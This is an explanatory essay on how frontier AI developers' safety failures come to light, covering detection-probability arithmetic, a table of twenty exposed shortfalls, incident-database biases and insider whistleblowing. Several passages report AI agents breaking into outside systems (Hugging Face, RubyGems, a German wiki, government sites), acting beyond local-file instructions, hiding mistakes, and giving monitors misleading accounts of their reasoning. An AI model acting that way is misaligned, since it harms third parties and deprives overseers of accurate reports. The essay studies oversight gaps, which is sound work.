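# Which AI developers' safety failures become public, and which stay hidden

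## Why might the failures we know about be a misleading sample?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They publish promises about safety, and a few laws now add duties. When a company falls short, the public may hear of it from a former employee, a newspaper, a firm whose computers a model broke into, or the company itself, or may not hear of it at all. Nobody keeps a complete list of such failures, so any judgement about which companies are careful and which are reckless rests on the cases that happened to become public.

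California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new model to outsiders. They may do this in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI published an early system card for GPT-4 in 2023, after giving specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks early versions of the model to probe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the card "unusually explicit" in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

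Many recent failures involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human help. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case OpenAI revealed in September 2026, in which a group of its agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions confined them to local files. This was an incident, meaning something a model did. A safety shortfall is a gap between what a developer did for safety and what it had promised, was required to do or could reasonably be expected to do. Incidents and shortfalls often occur together. OpenAI told Axios that the incidents arose partly because models had improved faster than it expected and partly because it had lacked the security controls to catch them. The missing controls may count as a shortfall.

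A cleaner example is OpenAI's broken promise to its "superalignment" team, which it set up in 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in the New Yorker, in passages that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. The pledge covered only what OpenAI owned or had ordered at the time, so fast growth afterwards could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. According to the article, when Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained, the chief technology officer told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it reserved its better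 hardware for work that made money.

Only insiders such as Leike and his colleagues could see this gap. Exposure is the moment the public learns of a shortfall, by whatever route.

### From shortfall to public knowledge

Before a safety failure becomes public, someone has to notice it and be willing and able to tell others. A journalist or official then has to take it up, and documents, further witnesses or the company's own admission have to confirm it.

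News of problems with a chatbot that Microsoft tested in India got stuck at nearly every one of these steps. Microsoft began testing the chatbot, built for its Bing search engine, there in November 2022. Users complained publicly online about its behaviour, but as Windows Central put it in the headline of *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, "no one noticed". The press paid attention only in February 2023, after the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its confines. Fortune (2023) then pointed out that users in India seemed to have run into the problem months earlier.

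The public could see the odd conversations, but not the missing safety clearance. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz describe an OpenAI employee pulling aside Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, as she left a meeting, to ask whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. A board member had now been told, but the public still did not know. When a group of OpenAI insiders later published an open letter, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found a single specific complaint from one of the letter's organisers in the accompanying press coverage, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied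 this, and only later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India.

The detection chance is the probability that a shortfall which exists becomes public within a stated time, say two years. It is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the one before:

detection chance = P(someone notices, given the shortfall) × P(that person tells, given noticing) × P(a journalist or official takes it up, given telling) × P(confirmation, given take-up)

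The formula has no factor for whether the shortfall occurred because all its factors are conditional on the shortfall having occurred. The multiplication is exact without assuming that the steps are independent, because each step includes the ones before it. Someone must notice the shortfall before telling others about it, and others can take it up only after being told.

Because the probabilities of the four steps multiply, modest differences at each step can produce a large difference in the overall chance of detection. If each step succeeds half the time, the detection chance is about 6%. If one developer's chance is 30% lower than a rival's at every step, a difference that would be hard to notice at any single step, its overall detection chance is only about a quarter of the rival's. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*,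 describe a similar series of filters for incidents on their way into public databases: detection, attribution to AI, the making of a record, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope. They conclude that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively".

Different factors affect whether a failure is noticed and whether it is disclosed. Noticing depends on monitoring, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report even if no one there hides anything. Disclosure depends on what the person disclosing stands to lose. OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement. According to Fortune (2024), Altman confirmed that the provision had existed but said the company had never used it to take anything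 back.

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that the failures we know about may be a misleading sample. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all the reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators mattered more to detection than the parties one would expect to find fraud, such as investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Access to information and the prospect of money made people more likely to come forward. Reputation was a weak motive, except for journalists in large cases. If the same holds for AI, journalists may not cover a modest lapse at a little-known developer even when an employee is ready to talk.

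Failures that developers report to officials may also stay hidden from the public. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. European rules likewise send reports of serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that there is no mandate to share them publicly.

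A shortfall can come out through an insider, a journalist, an outside victim, an outside tester, a court or official record, or the company itself. Each of these exposure routes raises the chance of detection. If a shortfall has a 10% chance of coming out through insiders and an independent 30% chance of coming out through a victim, its detection chance is 37%. If it hurts nobody outside the company, only the insider route remains and its detection chance is 10%.

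### What a ratio of known failures measures

For any developer, the number of known shortfalls is, on average, the true number times the detection chance. Dividing one developer's figure by another's gives an identity:

known shortfalls of A ÷ known shortfalls of B = (true shortfalls of A ÷ true shortfalls of B) × (detection chance of A ÷ detection chance of B)

Suppose developer A has 20 shortfalls, each with a 50% chance of being detected, and developer B has 40, each with a 10% chance. The public would then know of 10 shortfalls at A and 4 at B. A would look 2.5 times worse than B on the public record despite having half as many shortfalls, because each of its shortfalls is five times as likely to be detected (0.5 × 5 = 2.5).

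If outsiders know of 10 shortfalls at A and 4 at B, then A actually has more shortfalls than B if and only if a shortfall at A is less than 2.5 times as likely to be detected as one at B. Evidence about whistleblowers, press coverage and disclosure rules therefore bears directly on which company is worse.

Small counts are also noisy. Even if B's detection chance stays at exactly 10%, its known count would usually fall anywhere from two to six through luck. The spread is wider in practice because several shortfalls can come out together, as when one departing employee reveals five.

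Something close to this experiment has happened outside AI. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the Enron scandal, its former clients came under far closer scrutiny from new auditors, regulators, investors and the press. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says these companies had three times as much detected fraud as others. Comparisons of the years before the collapse had given no sign that Andersen's clients cheated more. If that is right, the closer scrutiny explains the threefold gap.

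### Three distortions

The identity holds for any two groups, so the record can be biased in three separate ways. The chance of detection can differ between developers, between kinds of practice, or between periods, and correcting for one of these differences leaves the other two in place.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the SEC except Alphabet, Google's parent. The incident databases behind the count rely on media coverage and, according to the study, overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. But coverage alone may not explain OpenAI's total. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three factors that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. ChatGPT has an enormous number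 of users, and more use means more real incidents even if each conversation is as safe as a competitor's. Before correcting for visibility, a comparison of developers therefore needs to define "worse" as either more failures in total or more failures for the same amount of activity.

A company that discloses its own failures would also look worse in the table than a rival that had the same failures and did not disclose them. In September 2026, OpenAI added six incidents to its record in one day by disclosing them. It said it did so voluntarily because the industry had no common framework for disclosure.

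Even within a single company, failures in some practices are more likely to become public than failures in others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to catch harm that is sudden, dramatic, plainly due to AI and suffered by articulate English speakers, and to miss harm that is slow and diffuse. Users can post a chatbot's insults on social media the same day, but only staff can know how much computing power a safety team received. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on X for cases of AI systems deceiving or working against their users, has a similar limitation. Professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality, and the true rate cannot be determined without the AI companies' internal monitoring data.

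Failures in unreleased models are even harder to see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some of the models had hidden how they reached their answers or given human monitors misleading explanations. Neither company's customers could have discovered this by using its products. Because the sources are unnamed and mostly warn about risk, the report does not establish a particular safety shortfall, and OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. But the report does show how much public knowledge of such failures depends on whether staff talk. Comparing public chatbot failures with failures in internal testing would mostly show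 how likely each kind is to be detected.

The chance that a failure is detected changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from media reports. More public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that the second effect is much stronger.

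Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and their results suggest how large the swings can be. They found two for 2024, and twelve entries for 2025 that represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the twelve entries were individual cases and three were composites, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Chatbots may well have done more harm in 2025, but it would be unreasonable to infer a five-thousandfold increase from these counts.

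Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are nonetheless safer than absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's. This follows from the identity, but only if the bias does stay constant. Under its new procedure, OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. If it does, its known incidents should rise from late 2026 even if its models behave exactly as before. The most recent months also always look better than they were, because some of their shortfalls have not yet become public (truncation).

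Selection limits what we can conclude from comparisons and totals, but it doesn't make any single exposed fact false. If OpenAI gave its safety team a tenth of what it had promised, that remains true however many promises other developers broke unobserved. In the confirmation step, witnesses and documents settle whether a given allegation is accurate. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), for example, treats the AI Incident Database as a record more of what people reported than of what occurred. It makes no claims about AI incidents in general, and compares similar documented cases in which someone did or did not respond to the harm.

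Known cases also give a minimum count, if they were soundly confirmed. The public record shows that the invented developer A had at least 10 shortfalls and B at least 4, but it sets no maximum for either. A developer with no known shortfalls could still have had 40.

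## Whose failures have come out, and who brought them out?

The table below lists twenty safety failures at companies that train large general-purpose models, all made public between January 2023 and December 2026. In each case, the company broke a promise, neglected something outsiders could reasonably expect of it, or failed to stop its models from doing something nobody had authorised. Each case is supported by a document, several insiders, a named witness, someone outside the company who found the failure, or the company's own admission; a single unnamed source was not enough. The table leaves out cases where a model insulted a user or gave a wrong answer, because there are thousands of them and they reveal little about how a company handles safety.

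This rule excludes some well-known stories. It leaves out the November 2026 report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models, because the report establishes no particular shortfall. It also leaves out an entry that the AI Incident Database (2026) dates to March 2026, in which advice from an AI agent inside Meta "allegedly" exposed sensitive data to employees with no right to see it. Lobbying is excluded too. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately, under which only the Commerce Secretary could have gone to court to halt a dangerous training run, but that is a policy dispute rather than a lapse in Anthropic's own safety work.

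A dash marks a date or route that the sources for that row do not establish. "At once" means that managers made the decision themselves, so the company knew from the start. "Insider, via press" means that employees or leaked documents supplied the facts and a journalist published them.

| Developer | Shortfall | Began | Company knew | Became public | Exposure route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Image generator stayed on offer after an employee warned of violent and sexualised pictures | — | Dec 2023 | early 2024 | insider |
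| OpenAI | Exit contracts put the shares of departing critics at risk | 2019 | April 2023 (signed papers) | 17 May 2024 | insider, via press |
| OpenAI | Safety team never got its promised 20% of computing power | July 2023 | at once | 21 May 2024 | insider, via press |
| Microsoft | GPT-4 tested in India without safety-board approval | late 2022 | — | June 2024 | insider, via press |
| OpenAI | Intruder read internal staff messages; company told no one outside | early 2023 | by April 2023 | July 2024 | insider, via press |
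| DeepSeek | Database with chat logs open to the internet | — | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | outside tester |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro released without its safety documentation | March 2025 | at once | April 2025 | journalist |
| OpenAI | Safety tests cut from months to days | — | at once | April 2025 | insider, via press |
| Meta | Internal rules allowed chatbots romantic talk with minors | — | at once | Aug 2025 | insider, via press |
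| xAI | Grok produced child abuse material; no reports to the US clearing house in 2024 | 2024 | — | Sept 2025 | insider, via press |
| xAI | Two or three people in the whole safety organisation | 2025 | at once | by Feb 2026 | insider, via press |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a host for AI models, during a test | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | outside victim |
| Anthropic | Models broke into three outside organisations during tests | April 2026 | — | July 2026 | company itself |
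| OpenAI | Agents took over a dormant German wiki | spring 2026 | weeks earlier | 4 Sept 2026 | journalist |
| OpenAI | Agents intruded into RubyGems, a software package repository | — | — | by Sept 2026 | outside victim |
| OpenAI | Model broke into outside software in a UK government test | — | — | by Sept 2026 | outside tester |
| Anthropic | Model did the same in the same series of tests | — | — | by Sept 2026 | outside tester |
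| OpenAI | Six cases of models hiding mistakes, passing on instructions and similar | Oct 2025 | May to Aug 2026 | 16 Sept 2026 | company itself |
| OpenAI | Agents got into an Australian Medicare site | — | — | 23 Sept 2026 | — |
| OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites | summer 2026 | — | 25 Sept 2026 | company itself |

Most of the insider cases from 2025 onwards appear in *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who want to report concerns from inside AI companies. The New York Times first reported the 2023 intrusion, and the security firm Wiz found DeepSeek's open database. The main accounts of the 2026 agent incidents are The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by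 Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch. AIWI and Koch both want more people to blow the whistle, and AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate its cases.

### Counting the rows

OpenAI has eleven of the twenty rows, and no other developer has more than two.

| Developer | Insider | Journalist | Outside victim | Outside tester | Company itself | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
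| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

OpenAI still leads when the cases are counted differently, but the size of its lead changes. Seven of its eleven rows are model or agent incidents that became public in 2026. Treating these as a single failure to contain agents gives OpenAI five of fourteen cases. Counting separately the six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September gives it sixteen of twenty-five. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so the exact figure of eleven should not be given much weight.

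Insiders brought out eight of the ten cases that became public before 2026 and none of the nine that followed, not counting xAI's tiny safety team, which became known at some point before March 2026. (Reuters may have had inside help on the German wiki, since it knew that OpenAI officials had decided to keep quiet.) The most likely reason is that the failures themselves changed. A broken staffing promise happens inside a company, but an agent that breaks into someone else's server leaves traces on a machine the developer does not control. Insiders had not stopped speaking out in general, since AIWI found sixteen anonymous disclosures through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

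The other routes also contributed to some of the company's own disclosures. OpenAI published its six incidents twelve days after Reuters exposed the wiki takeover. According to The Standard, OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover because it did not consider it a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged other cases, including RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. (The Standard does not name those third parties; the table counts RubyGems as an outside victim.) In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. The Russian-language outlet The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей* reported that when OpenAI introduced one in September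 2026, it admitted its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and rarer than they should have been. Under the new rules an incident need not have harmed anyone or belong to a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI called the six an initial set and not a full account.

No failure in the table came out through a court or an official record. Companies' filings with the US stock-market regulator carry legal liability for false statements, but they do little to fill this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout most of the period, and listed companies' filings rarely mention actual events. *Whose Risks Count?* found that the companies themselves had reported only 33 of its 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the filings mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after the event. In nearly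 nine out of ten of the 845 incidents where the filings mentioned it both before and after, companies left the wording unchanged or added nothing about the risk.

The column for when the company knew is the weakest. Eight of its cells are blank, and five more rely on the inference that managers know about their own decisions. For the eight blank cells, public accounts don't show whether the company knew of the problem and stayed silent or never noticed it.

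The table also doesn't record promises kept. It shows that OpenAI broke its computing pledge, but not how many other pledges it honoured, so the rows cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for any company. They also give every case the same weight, whether it is a takeover of an abandoned wiki or a safety organisation of three people at a company training some of the largest models. Chinese developers have a single row, for a database that anyone scanning the internet could have found, and no insider at a Chinese company appears. Alibaba and Moonshot both train large models but have no rows, and their absence is equally consistent with good conduct and poor visibility.

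### How other counts compare

Published counts rank the developers differently from the table above. In *Whose Risks Count?*, only Google's parent, Alphabet, has more incidents than OpenAI, and TikTok, Anthropic and X follow OpenAI among the private companies. Google has only one row in the table. An incident database records harm from almost any AI system, so it includes misleading images in Google's search results and a Gemini chatbot that told a student to die. Google's search engine alone gives it far more chances to appear than a company that only sells a chatbot. The table, by contrast, lists lapses in how companies handle safety, and few such lapses at Google have become public.

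The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers incidents since 2015 involving one of the ten most frequently reported developers. OpenAI accounts for 14% of them and Meta for 10%. OpenAI's figure jumped in 2023, after the public release of ChatGPT. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) instead counted incidents in the AI Incident Database by deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. Tesla led with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28, while OpenAI had 20, or 3% of the total. The two results are compatible because a scammer or a shop that uses OpenAI's model is the deployer, so the incident adds to OpenAI's count as a developer but not as a deployer.

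AIWI's collection is the closest to the table in coverage. Six of its sixteen anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, whereas the table has eleven rows for OpenAI and only two for xAI. AIWI counts only insiders' disclosures, so it excludes the agent incidents that victims and outside testers revealed after February 2026. It also chose the 22 named and anonymous cases it published from more than 70 whistleblowing cases it reviewed, and a different editor might have chosen others.

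OpenAI ranks near the top of all four counts of developers, but the counts draw on the same press coverage. If reporters watch OpenAI more closely than its rivals, all four counts will be skewed toward it, and their agreement adds little to the evidence from any one of them.

### Known biases of the incident databases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers who submit news reports. When *From Incidents to Insights* downloaded it in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident. A handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and the most active were current or former editors of the database, so their reading habits and interests shape what it contains. The monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is larger and groups news articles about AI into events. *Whose Risks Count?* took 6,129 of its 9,001 incidents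 from the monitor, but first had to check every entry for whether any harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it.

Databases can also miss incidents reported in languages other than English. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described an effort to search Balkan and Southeastern European news for incidents it had previously missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases, warns that its sources rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. It also found that every incident had reached the databases through a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and that none included a child's own account.

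The databases miss slow harm partly because of how they define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that they define it as a single event, and that one requires the event to be "sudden".

Even when a database includes an incident, it may not name the company that built the system. The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in MIT's tracker. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the records of 1,706 out of 3,828 cases of malicious use name no company. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that one reason is that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but leave out which tool the scammers used to create them. Meta's high count therefore includes some failures that began with another company's model.

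Companies could correct much of this, since they know their own systems best. But the AI Incident Database notes that writing down a harm helps anyone who wants to sue over it. It cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction, with about two thousand further lawsuits pending the result. In 2023 the database began recording official responses from the companies involved, and only 5.8% of new incidents received one.

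*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the counts companies publish themselves depend on how hard each company looks, which can make them misleading. According to AIWI, xAI filed no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, while other AI companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports. A ranking by number of reports would have made xAI look like the safest company in the industry. More than 30 current and former workers later said that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child abuse material when users asked for it.

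### What a journalist needs

In eight of the nine insider rows, a journalist had to decide that the story was worth printing and safe to print. These stories tend to be based on a document or several sources, and to involve a well-known company that failed to keep a specific promise or meet a specific standard.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) relied on half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made the promise in public and included a number. The company was also already in the news, since Jan Leike had resigned from the team a few days earlier and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused OpenAI of imitating her voice.

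The promise was vaguer than it looked. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its word by May 2024, ten months into the four years. That defence is weak because all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and OpenAI had just disbanded the team, so it could not receive the bulk in year four. Without the 20% figure, the story would have been that researchers wanted more computing power, which is true in every laboratory.

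Documents matter most when a company denies something. On 17 May 2024, a Vox reporter wrote that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former staff for life from criticising the company and forbade them even to admit that the agreement existed (Willison, 2024). The next day Altman said he had not known that the company could take back vested shares. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained hundreds of internal documents, some signed by senior executives. Business Insider reported that Altman himself had signed one, dated 10 April 2023, which set up the company that handled OpenAI's shares and gave that company sweeping powers over them. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, but it moved the argument from whether the provision existed to who was responsible for it. In a leaked message quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested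 equity if they criticize publicly*, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. OpenAI dropped the clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them.

Less than three weeks later, thirteen current and former employees published the insiders' open letter, which asked for the right to warn the public about AI risks. It came with no documents. It had more signatories than Kahn had sources, and about half of them gave their names, but Platformer thought readers looking for striking allegations would be disappointed. According to the letter, confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from saying more. If so, a company that binds its staff tightly faces fewer public complaints, and those that do come out are vague and get less space from reporters.

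Coverage of the letter also shows how a familiar name attracts attention. Two of the thirteen signatories came from Google DeepMind, but the headlines of Platformer's story and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* mentioned only OpenAI. That was defensible, since the other eleven came from OpenAI, but people who read only the headlines would not have learned of any unease at Google.

What counts as news also changes. In 2024 Platformer complained that the debate about AI safety had grown tedious, because the harm done by chatbots had been more funny than frightening. Two years later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Reuters investigated the takeover of an unused wiki. That story would probably not have run in 2024. So there are probably many OpenAI rows from September 2026 partly because reporters had learned what to look for.

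Omissions are the failures least likely to become public. A break-in by an agent has a date, a victim and a log file, but when a company skips a safety test, outsiders see nothing. Six rows in the table mainly concern omissions: OpenAI's missing computing power and shortened tests, Microsoft's missing approval in India, xAI's missing reports and missing safety staff, and Google's missing documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Insiders brought out all but Google's, which anyone could notice because the company had committed to publishing such documents.

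In nearly all six cases, a reporter could also compare what was missing with what should have been there. OpenAI had promised 20%. Its testers had once had six months and had found some dangerous capabilities only after two, so they could tell that a few days was too short. Microsoft was supposed to seek a board's approval, and xAI's zero could be compared with its competitors' 67,000. No such comparison exists for a test that a company never planned, promised or ran before, and the only people who could report its absence are those who thought of it and were overruled.

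## What decides whether an insider speaks?

Insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors with first-hand knowledge, revealed eight of the ten cases in the table that became public before 2026. In most of those cases, other people probably knew the same facts and kept quiet. Whether an insider speaks depends on what they can see, how much it seems to matter, what they could lose by talking, what the law protects, and whether there is anyone worth telling.

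### What an insider weighs

Frontier developers divide their work among teams, and few people see the whole of a shortfall. A safety researcher knows how many days the company allowed for a test. An infrastructure engineer can see which teams get the computing power but may never have heard what the company promised them. The number of people who know matters a good deal. If n people know of a shortfall, and each has the same independent chance p of telling a journalist, then

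P(at least one tells) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five people each have a 10% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With fifty people at 2% each, it is 64%. The real gap between small and large groups is probably wider, because managers can more easily work out who talked in a team of five, which gives each member more reason to keep quiet. The chances also aren't really independent, since one frightening dismissal can halve everybody's at once. With five people at 5% each, the chance that at least one speaks is only 23%.

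Someone who has seen a shortfall may not think it worth reporting. Unlike fraud, a shortened safety test may have harmed nobody, so whoever objects to it has to argue that something bad could have got through. Some insiders also suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the internal reporting system. Another insider, in an anonymous survey, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no percentages for these views, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey are probably warier than their colleagues.

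Insiders who speak out risk large losses. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He couldn't have known that OpenAI would later give way. Employees who stay could lose future payouts. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without having to show a good reason (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). A foreign employee whose right to live in the United States depends on the employer's sponsorship usually has 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor or leave.

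Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that the prospect of money made people more likely to report corporate fraud. At an AI developer, insiders mostly stand to gain financially by staying silent. The SEC pays people who report securities fraud, but it pays nothing for reports of a safety shortfall that misleads no investor.

Most people who do speak try their own company first. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won SEC awards had done so, according to the agency's 2021 report, which AIWI cites. Reporting internally may be risky. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share doesn't show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones, because if most reports are internal, most retaliation cases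 will involve internal reporters even when the risk is the same. The 90% is higher than the three-quarters, but award winners are an unusual group, so the comparison is weak evidence of extra risk. A stronger reason for caution is that an internal complaint gives the company a suspect if a similar story later appears in a newspaper.

Outside help has grown since 2024, when Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl founded AIWI. Insiders can use it to find free legal advice or apply for grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders who are unsure whether a problem is serious put a technical question to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

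### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three wanted people to be able to go on reading how AI models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for preserving it, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni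 posted a link to it in a company chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and colleagues then wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent it to Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to talk to him.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for another reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to conduct a limited inquiry. METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, who worked in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging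 app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal messages to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later managers summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

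OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a public statement reported by the Associated Press (2026), it referred to a breach of trust. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, without describing the conduct. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. If this account is right, the case is fairly ordinary, since many companies would dismiss someone who discussed valuable designs through private channels, whatever their views on safety. Employers also rarely publish the evidence in personnel cases, so the lack of detail proves little.

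Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. They say they got no written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a letter quoted by Koch and his co-authors, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They recall being given different reasons for the dismissal. Korbak says managers told him he had used unsanctioned channels, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says they told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI dismissed at least two people largely for doing work it had given them.

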